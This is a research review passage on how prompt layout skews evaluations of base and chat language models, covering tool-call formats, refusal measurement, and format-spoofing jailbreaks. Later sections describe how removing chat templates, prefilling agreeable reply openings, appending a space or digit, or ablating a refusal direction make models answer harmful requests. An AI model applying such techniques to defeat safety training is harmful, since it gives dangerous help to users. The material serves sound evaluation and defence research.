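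If the format were the only obstacle, supplying the start of the JSON answer should help. It raised the score of Qwen 3 4B's base model from 58% to 80%, but the Gemma model scored 1.3% with it and 2.0% without it. Llama's base model was not tested this way. On MetaTool, another benchmark, models choose from ten similar tools, and the prompt asked only for a tool name and supplied the start of the answer. Llama's base model scored 63%, not far below the chat model's 75%, while Gemma's scored 6%. Llama's poor result on BFCL therefore seems mostly due to format, but Gemma's must have another explanation.

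Oh and colleagues come closest to testing an unfamiliar tool format. They tested eight base models and their chat versions, once with the chat version's template and tool-call parser and once with the plain-text layout. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on multi-turn BFCL tasks, where the checker compares the final state of a simulated environment with the correct one.

| Model | Base, chat template | Base, plain text | Chat model, chat template | Chat model, plain text |
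|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 32.8 | 78.0 | 7.5 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.0 | 13.2 | 33.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 19.1 | 35.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9 | 14.9 | 58.9 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.9 | 33.8 | 69.8 | 48.5 |
| Average of all eight | 5.6 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 16.3 |

With the chat template, six of the eight base models did not solve a single task in 32 attempts at each. In plain text, Gemma 4 31B's base model solved 86.5% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. A model that is bad at a task usually still succeeds occasionally, so a score of zero suggests that the parser accepted none of its calls. In plain text, base models averaged 15.6% and chat models 16.3%. Most of the chat models' lead on this test depends on using their own format.

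The chat template didn't hurt base models on ACEBench, which mixes single calls with longer tasks. They averaged 44.2% with the template and 42.6% in plain text. ACEBench has its own system prompts and checker, so a model may be able to score there without the native call syntax, though Oh and colleagues don't say this. If so, the zeros on BFCL come from the tool-call format rather than the chat template as a whole.

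Qwen3.5's two base models already wrote calls that the native parser accepted. The most likely reason is that their training included the format. Developers do add such data early. In mid-training, *K2-Horizon* (2026) used all nine combinations of three ways to describe tools and three ways to call them. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training on records of coding sessions from six agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools).

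A zero on BFCL can also come from the scoring. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) found that in its setup the standard scorer rejects a correct call if the key is "function" instead of "name". The scorer also counts any answer without a parseable call as a correct decision not to call. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), one small model consequently scored 0 on every category that needs a call and 100 on the one that needs none. With a more lenient parser, it got 24.7% of calls right in one group of categories and 39.2% in another. (The paper calls it a base model, but that may only mean the model before the paper's own fine-tuning.)

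### Learning to use an interpreter from rewards

*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math base models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, using only reinforcement learning. The prompt is a short description of a conversation, with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" and an instruction to combine reasoning with programs. The share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps. The 7B model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, 14 points higher than a model trained by reinforcement learning without the interpreter.

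After a block of code, the model tends to open a block labelled "output" and invent the result. ToRL uses this habit to decide when to run the code. When the label appears, the software pauses the model, runs the code and inserts the real output where the model would have written its own. Li and colleagues also left the inserted text out of the training loss, so the model was no longer trained to predict such text as it had been in pre-training. This made training more stable.

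*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) reports similar results from the general Qwen2.5 base model, using stop strings at the start and end of each code block. The trained 7B model used code in 89% of its answers and averaged 52.3% on three sets of math problems. SimpleRL-Zero, which had no tools, averaged 39.1%, though its training also differed in other ways. Qwen2.5's ordinary chat model had access to the interpreter but never used it.

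Neither project required the base model to learn a new format. Fenced Python followed by its output is common on the web, and Qwen2.5-Math wrote code in four out of ten answers at the start. Reinforcement learning can only reward calls that the model makes at least occasionally, so it would have nothing to reward if each call had to begin with a tag the model had never been trained to use. *ReTool* (2025), which also trains models to use an interpreter, begins with supervised examples. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reproduced ReTool with 2,000 such examples, in a format that puts special tags around the code and the interpreter's output.

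### Changing only the syntax

Most leaderboards hide the effect of syntax. *When2Call* (2025) notes that each tool-calling model has its own preferred format and that BFCL has separate code for each one. Version 4 of BFCL does test format sensitivity, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* measured how often ten finished models wrote correctly formatted calls in five coding environments, each with its own syntax. GLM-4.7 scored 100% in one environment and 0% in another. Qwen's own model, trained on many formats, scored between 83% and 98%. When the Qwen team increased the number of formats in training while keeping the amount of data fixed, results on a set of real software bugs improved. Mid-training on sessions from one agent framework carried over poorly to others, but frameworks differ in their tools and working methods as well as in syntax.

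Experiments that change the tool-call format often change other things too. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) replaced structured calls with plain language, and accuracy on reworded prompts rose from 69.9% to 85.3%. But the model also had to go through every available tool in each response, which could account for some of the gain. *Notation Matters* (2026) isolates the format better by rewriting BFCL's tool descriptions and calls in other notations while keeping the tasks the same. In multi-turn tasks, it could change only the descriptions because BFCL's checker accepts only Python calls.

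None of these studies isolates the effect of an unseen tool format on a base model, and no other published test seems to. Oh and colleagues changed the prompt, the template and the parser together. A cleaner experiment would use a base model with searchable training data, such as OLMo 2, and simple requests that each need one tool call. Every request would appear in three versions with identical functions and wording: ordinary JSON, an invented syntax of similar length that has been checked to be absent from the training data, and JSON between untrained control tokens.

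Each step should be scored separately, with the correct text supplied for the steps before it. To score the choice of function, one can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed names. For syntax, using both a strict and a lenient parser would separate small errors from real failures. To test whether the model stops after the call, one can run it without stop strings and count how often it writes the result itself. To test whether the final answer uses the returned result, the software could return an unlikely one, such as 30 degrees below zero in Palo Alto, and check whether the answer repeats it.

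The whole experiment should be run both without worked examples and with several. If the invented syntax is difficult only because it is new, a few examples should remove most of the gap between it and ordinary JSON. Examples should help much less with the control tokens, because the vectors for those tokens stay the same however often they appear in the prompt.

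## Reading safety evaluations of base models

A base model that scores zero on a tool-use test may have failed only at the format. A format failure in a safety test usually looks like good behaviour, because a model that repeats the question or writes nonsense gives no harmful help. Researchers run safety tests on base models to find out how much of a chat model's caution comes from pre-training, and how dangerous a model with public weights is before anyone trains it further. The layout of the prompt can change the answer to either question.

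### Refusals without safety training

Base language models can refuse harmful requests without assistant training, although many researchers used to assume otherwise. In a September 2024 experiment, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) each received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. A program counted the replies that began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models made from them refused 90%.

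The experimenters could not use the same kind of prompt for all three models. Qwen's base model worked with Qwen's chat template. Given Gemma's template, the Gemma base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so the experimenters replaced "model" with "assistant" in the template and added colons. They mention no other changes, so presumably the control tokens stayed in place and a few ordinary characters made the difference. That fits the document-type account, since "assistant:" looks more like a speaker's label in a dialogue than "model" does. Anyone scoring the original Gemma outputs would have found very few refusals and probably very few harmful replies.

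For LLaMA 1, the experimenters kept the speaker labels of Vicuna, its chat version, but dropped Vicuna's opening description of the assistant so that the base model wouldn't pick up the behaviour from the prompt. A follow-up test used Pythia 12B, an open base model whose training data predate ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with only "User:" and "Assistant:" around the request, and 100% with Vicuna's preamble. The preamble's two sentences describe a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and don't mention safety or refusing. The weights were the same in both tests, so neither figure can be called Pythia's refusal rate without naming the prompt.

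Many refusals by Pythia and LLaMA 1 were "incompetent", meaning the model claimed not to understand the request or not to know how to do it. People often write such things on the internet, including about harmless requests. A program that looks for "I'm sorry" can't distinguish these replies from refusals on moral grounds.

Critics doubted that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 counted as base models. Qwen 1.5's pre-training probably included instruction data, as Qwen2's did. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pre-training data, which could raise the refusal rate by itself, because refusals make up more of the remaining responses to harmful requests once the harmful ones are removed. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests, which is harder to explain this way because its data predate ChatGPT. But its refusals were short and blunt, while those of the two newer models often sounded like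 a chat model's. Ordinary text seems to be enough to teach a model that people refuse such requests, and the newer data probably taught the newer models to refuse like an assistant.

The experimenters also looked for a mechanism. They averaged a model's internal activations over 32 harmful instructions, subtracted the average over 32 harmless ones, and called the difference the refusal direction. With $\hat r$ as this direction scaled to length one, they could remove it from any activation $c$:

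$$c' = c - (c \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

Adding a multiple of the refusal direction at one layer made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but it made them refuse harmless ones as well, so this shows only that a base model can be pushed into refusing. Removing the direction is more informative. Removal almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, which suggests that assistant training strengthened a mechanism the models already had, but it did not work in LLaMA 1's base model.

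### The first word of the reply

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) kept the layout fixed and changed only how the reply begins. Most of the paper is about mathematics, where the right opening word raised the Olmo-3-7B base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. For the safety test, they placed each request between "User:" and "Assistant:", wrote the first word or two of the reply, and let the model continue.

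The requests came from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The model answered each prompt eight times, and generation stopped if the model started another user turn. WildGuard, a model trained for this purpose, classified separately whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table gives percentages. The paragraph break is a single token containing a full stop and two line breaks.

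| Opening of the reply | Refusals, unsafe prompts | Refusals, safe prompts | Harmful replies, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
| Space, then "Okay," | 38.3 | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| Paragraph break, then "Okay," | 81.9 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Paragraph break, then "Sure," | 17.7 | 3.6 | 56.5 |
| Paragraph break, then "I'm sorry" | 99.4 | 89.1 | 0.1 |

The harmful-reply rate is 42.4% when "Okay," follows a space and 0.2% when it follows a paragraph break. Wang and colleagues trace this to the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training, and the model writes in that style after a paragraph break. Asked how to commit a massacre, it began after the paragraph break by noting what "the user" was asking and called the question serious and illegal. After a space, it went straight into instructions in one of its eight attempts. For the harmless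 question about Python, the model with the space wrote as the user, saying that it was trying to kill a Python process and asking how to do that.

Refusal and harm need separate labels because one doesn't determine the other. With the paragraph break and "Okay", 18% of the replies to unsafe prompts were not refusals, but only about 1% of those were harmful. The rest presumably discussed the request without helping. With no fixed opening, 62% of the non-refusals were harmful. An evaluator who counted every non-refusal as a success for the attacker would report a harmful-reply rate of 44% instead of 27% with no fixed opening, and 18% instead of 0.2% with the paragraph break and "Okay".

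The harm label is also sometimes wrong, because it covers replies that only repeat the request or begin to comply. When the reply had to open with "How", the model often just turned the request into a question, but WildGuard still labelled 89% of the non-refusals as harmful.

The last row of the table shows why a safety test needs harmless prompts. With the opening "I'm sorry", the model mostly stops distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones, yet that opening would look like the best one in a test with only unsafe prompts.

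Wang and colleagues added "Okay" by hand because it was not among the 20 most probable openings in either form, so the first row is the closest to what the model does on its own. Even in that row, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts had a standard deviation of five points across the eight runs. The paragraph break also didn't help two Qwen3 base models, which refused unsafe requests less often with the same opening, so an evaluator can't adopt one opening as the standard for all base models.

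### What a harmful-reply rate combines

A base model's harmful-reply rate depends on whether the model understood the format well enough to reply at all, on whose reply it is predicting, and on what that speaker does. Write $c$ for the probability of a coherent reply to the request, and $s$ for the speaker the model is portraying. If everything incoherent counts as harmless, then

$$p(\text{harmful}) = c \sum_s p(s \mid \text{coherent})\; p(\text{harmful} \mid s, \text{coherent}).$$

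Gemma's template lowered $c$. Vicuna's preamble probably changed the speaker from anyone who might answer a question online to a polite AI assistant. Most readers of a safety score are thinking of the last factor, the speaker's own conduct, which training on refusals is meant to change. Changing the speaker's name can have a similar effect without any training, because a base model will probably predict less scrupulous replies from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

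In the following invented example, two base models each receive 1,000 harmful requests and give 120 harmful replies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent replies | 200 | 960 |
| Written as an assistant | 100 | 900 |
| Harmful replies among these | 30 | 60 |
| Written as someone else | 100 | 60 |
| Harmful replies among these | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful share of all 1,000 outputs | 12% | 12% |
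| Harmful share of coherent replies | 60% | 12.5% |
| Harmful share of coherent replies by an assistant | 30% | 6.7% |

A report that gives only the 12% makes the models look equally safe. Among coherent replies, though, Model A's are almost five times as likely to give harmful help. If a better template raised its coherent replies to 96% and the harmful share of them stayed the same, its overall harmful-reply rate would rise from 12% to 58%. That share would probably change, because the requests Model A already answers may differ from the ones it garbles.

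The safety mid-training experiment by Zhao and colleagues may have this problem, because the mid-trained models had probably been trained more on the test's format than the original base models. If the format made some of the original models' replies incoherent, their measured attack success rates are too low, and mid-training helped more than it appears to have. The share of coherent replies from each model would show whether this happened.

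### When the judge reads nonsense

The formula above assumes that incoherent text counts as harmless. An automatic judge doesn't always treat it that way. If the judge wrongly labels a share $f$ of incoherent outputs as harmful, and $h$ is the harmful share of coherent replies, then the measured rate is

$$m = c\,h + (1 - c)\,f.$$

With $f = 0.3$, Model A's measured rate becomes 36% and Model B's 13%. The two models, which had looked equally safe, now look very different, but all of the change comes from garbled text.

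Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, observed this error in fine-tuned chat models. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen chat models on harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. One dataset, ARC, consists of school science questions with one-letter answers. Models trained on it also answered harmful questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3, the judge, labelled many of those letters unsafe. In the versions with the best ARC accuracy, the harmful-reply rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the 8-billion one. It's unclear how much of that rise came from more harmful answers and how much from mislabelled letters.

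The models in that experiment had all been through assistant training, so it doesn't measure how often judges misclassify the outputs of base models. But base models produce the same kinds of output that the judge got wrong, such as fragments, repeated prompts and answers in the wrong format. The error rate may well be higher for base models, because judges are normally trained on exchanges with chat models.

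Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model (they used GPT-2), and a high value suggests incoherence. This isn't enough for base models, because a model that extends the question, copies it, or writes a fluent page about something else gets a low perplexity without replying. A better check is whether the output is an attempt to answer the question, which Liu and colleagues counted in their template experiment.

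Even when the text is coherent, the conclusion can depend on the measure and the test set. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge that scored compliance instead of harm. For the smallest Llama model, the two judges' scores often moved in opposite directions during training. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than before on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

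### Completing a harmful text

A safety evaluation can avoid the format problem by not using a conversation. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) measures safety during pre-training, when a model hasn't yet learned to chat. Its test, JB-Completions, turns harmful requests into the beginnings of texts, which the model then continues. For example, "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" might become "To pick your neighbour's lock, start by".

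Any base model can handle such a prompt, so the first factor in the formula is close to one for a reasonably capable model. However, the speaker is now the author of an already harmful text rather than an assistant, and such authors rarely break off to apologise. A high score shows that the model can continue a harmful document with more harmful text, but it is weak evidence about what the same model would write after "Assistant:".

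Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, ran the test on base models with 1.7 billion parameters. They had inserted a short verdict of safe or unsafe into the pre-training text after every hundred words or so. They put the end-of-text token after each unsafe verdict so that the model could learn to recognise harmful text and stop. The attack success rate was 9.9% for an ordinary base model, 2.9% for the one trained with verdicts, and 1.0% for one trained with both verdicts and short hints linking the passages.

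The test suits this training method, which acts on documents and needs no assistant. The ordinary model's low attack success rate is harder to interpret, because that model was trained on only 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, filtered for quality and safety, and may have been unable to continue many of the prompts. Li and colleagues report only the attack success rate for this test. A matching set of harmless beginnings would show how often each model continues sensibly and how often the verdicts end a harmless text too early.

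The paper reports both how often finished chat models fail to refuse and how often they comply under attack, because small models often neither refuse nor comply. One attack adds an optimised string of odd tokens to the request. Under this attack, the ordinary chat model failed to refuse 90% of the time on one set of harmful requests, but only 21% of its replies complied. On another set, it failed to refuse 34% of the time and complied 36% of the time. Compliance can exceed non-refusal because some replies open with an apology and then help.

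*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also uses the completion test for its base models, then switches to standard sets of harmful requests after instruction training. Each test is sensible for its stage, but a change in attack success rate between stages would reflect both the training and the different test, so the rates are comparable only among models at the same stage.

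### Choosing between two actions

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model behaves worse if its training data describe AI systems that behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the texts about AI. Each of the 4,174 questions in their test puts an AI in a situation, such as designing its own successor, and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one, labelled A and B. The prompt tells the model that it is an AI and ends with "Answer:" and an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter.

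All the models in this design read a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions during mid-training so that they would know the format. The prompt specifies who is speaking, and the answer can be scored without a judge. Some wordings had made the models strongly prefer one letter regardless of content, so Tice and colleagues used four versions of the prompt, each with the two actions in both orders, and averaged over the eight variants of each question.

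For 2,671 of the questions, there were thousands of synthetic documents per question about AIs in similar situations. On these questions, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 51% when about 1% of the training data consisted of documents in which the AI chooses the misaligned action, and 9% when the same amount of text showed the AI choosing the aligned action. On the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents, the rates were 40%, 40% and 6%, in the same order.

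These percentages are choices on paper. They measure which of two described actions the model expects an AI to select, and Tice and colleagues themselves distinguish this from the ability to carry out either one. They also need comparing with 50%, which is what a model would score if it always chose A, since each action comes first in half of the variants. Suppose a model answers a share $k$ of the questions on their content, choosing the misaligned action in a share $q$ of those, and guesses the rest. Its score is

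$$kq + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - k).$$

A score of 45% could come from a model that considers every question and chooses the misaligned action in 45% of cases ($k = 1$, $q = 0.45$). It could equally come from a model that guesses nine times out of ten and always chooses the aligned action when it considers the content ($k = 0.1$, $q = 0$). We can therefore infer little from the scores of 45% and 51% about how either model expects an AI to behave. A score of 9% can't come from guessing, so the finding about aligned examples is much firmer. The result for another model in the paper, which saw the misaligned examples only in mid-training, is also much firmer because its score of 67% is well above the level of guessing.

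Changing which letter labels each action is an easy way to separate the two explanations of a middling score. If a model chooses the same action whichever letter labels it, it is probably responding to the content. Reporting the share of questions with a consistent choice would give multiple-choice tests a counterpart to the coherence figure for free text.

### A protocol for base models

An evaluation should present the same requests in several formats if its conclusions are meant to apply to the base model and not only to one prompt. The differences in score between formats are often more informative than the average score.

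| Version of the request | What a change in the score suggests |
|---|---|
| "User:" and "Assistant:" in ordinary text | a baseline for the others |
| The same layout with other role names, such as a teacher and a student | the result depends on the speaker |
| The same layout after a short description of the assistant | the result depends on how clearly the prompt defines the speaker |
| The chat template, with markers spelled out in ordinary text | the unfamiliar layout matters |
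| The chat template, with markers as control tokens | the tokens themselves matter, perhaps because they are untrained |
| The beginning of a document, without speakers | the result depends on there being a conversation |

Safety data may cover more role names than people expect. Maini and colleagues, for instance, trained their models on dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, but replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations.

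Each format needs a benign control set as well as the harmful requests. The safe half of XSTest works well because its prompts look like unsafe ones. A set of plainly harmless questions is also useful, because the share that the model answers coherently is the best estimate of whether it understood the format. Harmful requests are a less reliable test of this, since a model might respond to them vaguely for other reasons.

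For every format and both kinds of request, the evaluator should report the share of replies that are coherent, the share that are refusals and the share that are harmful, as well as the share of coherent replies that are harmful. Claims of inability should have their own category. Someone should read a random sample of outputs, including some that the judge labelled harmful but incoherent. It also helps to record who is speaking in each reply, since an output in the user's voice is neither a refusal nor compliance.

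Sampling details matter more than usual. A base model tends to write another user turn after its reply, so the evaluator has to decide where the reply ends before it is judged. Several samples per prompt are better than one. With one reply to each of 100 requests, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two formats could easily be chance.

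The evaluator should also publish the token IDs of at least one complete prompt per format. According to the guide to the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, turning on the chat template adds the markers but also removes the space that normally separates the question from the answer. It also turns any worked examples into earlier turns of a conversation and puts any prescribed start of the answer after the assistant marker. A reader who knows only that the template was "on" can't tell which of these changes affected the score, or whether the markers reached the model as control tokens. Next to the IDs, the evaluator should state whether the format occurred in the training data, as far as anyone can check.

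### Which conclusions a score supports

A score shows how often a model continues in a certain way given a particular layout. Comparisons between models are sound if both know the format equally well. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* meet that condition because they share an architecture and had the same practice with multiple-choice questions, so the fall from 45% to 9% is good evidence that the added documents changed what the model predicts about AI systems. Comparing the base versions of Gemma and Qwen, each with its own chat template, would not meet that condition. A high refusal rate in one format also doesn't show that a model has a general disposition to refuse, since Pythia's rate was 13% in one format and 100% in another.

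For misuse of open weights, the highest harmful-reply rate that an evaluator can find across formats is more relevant than the average, because someone who has the weights can pick the format and write the start of the reply. In Olmo's case, one word and a paragraph break raised the rate from 27% to 57%. Even the highest rate is a lower limit, because an attacker can also fine-tune the model. When Li and colleagues removed the protections that depend on the provider controlling fine-tuning and inference, attack success against their safest chat model rose from 7% to 80% after training on harmful examples. One person who tests models for dangerous capabilities reports, without published data, that a jailbreak or a few examples in the prompt usually get weaker answers than fine-tuning does. A reply can also be labeled harmful even if its content wouldn't work. A small model can comply with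 a request for dangerous instructions and get them wrong, so measuring the risk requires testing the model's knowledge as well as counting refusals.

A base model's score is least reliable for predicting how the later chat model will behave. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same assistant training and repeated the test. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents. The chat models had a system message identifying them as an AI assistant, which is the closest match to the wording of the base prompts.

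| Texts about AI in the training data | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned examples added only in mid-training | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |

After assistant training, the model trained on aligned examples was still the best by a wide margin. The model trained on misaligned examples throughout went from worse than the ordinary model to clearly better, while the one that saw them only in mid-training stayed worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that assistant training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model learned to represent it early on. A reader could not have told from the base scores alone which of the two models would improve so much.

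In the experiment by Li and colleagues, pre-training with safety verdicts cut the base model's attack success rate by more than two thirds, but this advantage disappeared after assistant training without verdicts. When the attacker supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, the resulting chat model complied 65% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary chat model. A model trained with verdicts in both stages complied 7% of the time.

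## Format spoofing against chat models

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from conversations in one fixed template, but later prompts may not follow it. *Format spoofing* is input that omits, alters or imitates the markup a chat model relies on, so that the model misidentifies the speaker. Anyone who runs an open model can remove or replace its template. A user who can only type messages may still be able to insert real control tokens if the software converts typed text into them. Anyone whose text reaches the model, including through a web page, can also imitate another role in ordinary text. A tokenizer setting can block typed control tokens, but it can't stop someone from removing the template or imitating a role in ordinary text.

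### Missing and foreign templates

Leaving out the template was enough to make several well-known chat models answer harmful requests. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, sent the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public test set, to eight chat models. They could change the template for four open models and for GPT-3.5, which a Microsoft service offered with raw text prompts. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the replies, and the table shows the percentage it judged harmful.

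| Layout of the request | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own template | 3.7 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| No markup | 40.4 | 55.6 | 12.7 | 50.0 | 76.9 |
| ChatML | 37.9 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Vicuna's template | – | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 77.7 |

Removing all markup raised Llama 3's rate of harmful replies from 0% to 50.0% (260 of 520 requests). It gave a harmful reply to only one request (0.2%) in one foreign template and eight (1.5%) in the other. Llama 3 still refused almost everything in these templates, even though its tokenizer splits the foreign markers into ordinary text and it therefore received none of the control tokens that normally mark its turns. Mistral gave fewer harmful replies in both foreign templates than in its own.

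Vicuna and GPT-3.5 did about as badly with a foreign template as with none. Tokenization can't explain the difference between models. Vicuna and Llama 2 share a tokenizer, so both received ChatML as the same tokens, yet their rates were 37.9% and 3.3%, respectively. The difference must come from their training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a similar failure in a small Brazilian-Portuguese chat model, which treated ChatML and two other foreign templates as "structural noise". The model's tokenizer comes without a chat template, so users of standard software can get the format wrong by accident.

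Jiang and colleagues also counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. By that measure, prompts without markup succeeded against Vicuna 90.6% of the time, more than twice the classifier's figure. Many of those replies presumably continued the request or drifted off topic, as base models do, without giving harmful help.

A complete template doesn't guarantee a refusal either. When Jiang and colleagues kept Llama 3's template intact but supplied a short, agreeable opening for the reply, the model gave harmful replies 84.2% of the time. The first few words of a reply evidently matter at least as much as the markup before them.

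### One appended space

Adding a single space to the end of a chat template, where the assistant's reply begins, can weaken refusals. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) discovered this through an error in another experiment and reported it in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*. They tested the added space on 100 AdvBench requests and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful, which agreed with their own reading in 74 of 80 cases.

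| Model | Harmful replies, normal template (%) | With one space added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 100 |
| Llama 7B (first version) | 1 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22 | 79 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0 | 37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 3 |

Lin and colleagues propose that the effect comes from pre-training data, in which a space is rarely its own token. In 10,000 web documents, the token after a lone space was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the six tokenizers they compared. A chat model that receives a lone space may therefore begin its reply with a number, which starts a list of instructions instead of an apology. With the space added, Vicuna began 82% of its replies with a number and Mistral 97%, while neither did so without it.

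This can't be the whole explanation, because the first Llama never began with a number and still stopped refusing. Meta never released a chat version of the first Llama, so its row may well describe a base model in another model's chat template. If so, it is odd that the model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests before the space was added.

Lin and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning protected Llama 2 from the added space, because the model normally begins its replies with one. To test this, they trained Vicuna on 1,000 general examples with a space before each reply. When the space was added, Vicuna then gave harmful replies 23% of the time, compared with 99% after the same training without those spaces. Other punctuation still bypassed the refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 were no worse with an added space, but a single digit in the same place raised Claude's harmful-reply rate from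 0% to 28% and GPT-3.5's from 19% to 58%.

### Does a chat model without its template revert to its base model?

One popular explanation for these failures is that a chat model without its template "reverts to the base model". On this view, assistant training adds behaviour that only the template switches on. If so, an unfamiliar template should be as bad as none, two chat models made from the same base should behave alike without the markup, and their replies should resemble the base model's replies to the same prompts.

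The simplest version of this explanation is that a chat model reverts to its base model without its own template. Llama 3's refusals in foreign templates contradict this, and so does a comparison in Jiang and colleagues' table. Vicuna and Llama 2's chat model share a base model and a tokenizer, so if both had reverted, they should have given harmful replies at the same rate without markup. Vicuna gave harmful replies to 40.4% of requests, and Llama 2's chat model to 12.7%.

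A weaker version of the document-type account fits better, in which a template is one of several signs that a text is a conversation with an assistant. ChatML contains the words "user" and "assistant", which are such signs even for a model that has never seen the format, and a bare request lacks them. Explaining Vicuna and GPT-3.5 also requires assuming that some training ties refusals more narrowly to one format.

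The most direct way to measure reversion is to put the base model in the same test. For any behaviour, let $b$ be the base model's score on plain text, $n$ the chat model's score without its template, and $t$ its score with the template. Then

$$\rho = \frac{t - n}{t - b}$$

is 0 if removing the template changes nothing and 1 if it brings the chat model all the way back to the base model's score.

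*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) makes this comparison for eight pairs of models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Its prompts invite the models to describe themselves, for example by asking what it is like to be the model, rather than making harmful requests. A "disclaimer" is a statement such as "I'm just a language model". The last column applies the formula to Maczan's averages.

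| Measure | Base | Chat, no template | Chat, template | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer (%) | 12 | 36 | 53 | 0.41 |
| Strength of self-reference (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| Replies that claim feelings or experiences (%) | 5.5 | 15 | 1 | 3.1 |

Without the template, the chat model moves about halfway back to the base model's behavior on two measures. Partial reversion can't explain the third, because the chat model then claims experiences almost three times as often as the base model does. Assistant training apparently taught the models to write about themselves and, under the template, to deny having feelings. Removing the template weakens the habit of denying feelings more than the habit of writing about themselves.

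Maczan also averaged each model's internal activations in the three conditions. Without the template, the chat model's activations lay 38% of the way from the base model's to those of the chat model with the template, and they fell between the two in all eight pairs. This measures position only along a single line, so the activations could also differ from both in other directions.

The closest comparison for harmful requests is in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026). Llama 3.1 8B's chat model gave harmful replies to 16.7% of complete questions with its template and 32.9% without it. The base model scored 0% because it ended the text almost immediately after each question. Taken literally, these scores give a $\rho$ of about −1, meaning that removing the template moved the chat model away from its base. But the base model's zero is a format failure,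 so it doesn't show what the base model would write if it answered.

By contrast, Qwen3-4B gave fewer harmful replies without its template (24.3%) than with it (42.4%). Kim and colleagues don't explain this, but the model may answer fewer questions of any kind without the template. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained any trace of harm. Human raters judged 24.8% of Llama's replies harmful, while the automatic judge's figure was 32.9%.

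These results suggest instead that learning to answer carries over to unfamiliar formats more easily than learning to refuse. If so, a chat model without its template could be more dangerous than either its base model, which often fails to answer, or the same model with its template, which refuses.

There is some evidence that refusals are partly tied to the template. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained small chat models to imitate larger ones on harmless data, with or without the chat template, and used the template in all safety tests. On one set of requests, the attack success rate of a small Gemma model rose from 16.0% to 19.2% after training without the template and to 51.4% after training with it. Training with the template seems to overwrite more of what the model had learned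 to do when the template is present. Attack success rose this much only when both the small model and its teacher used the template, and training with it also gave better general answers.

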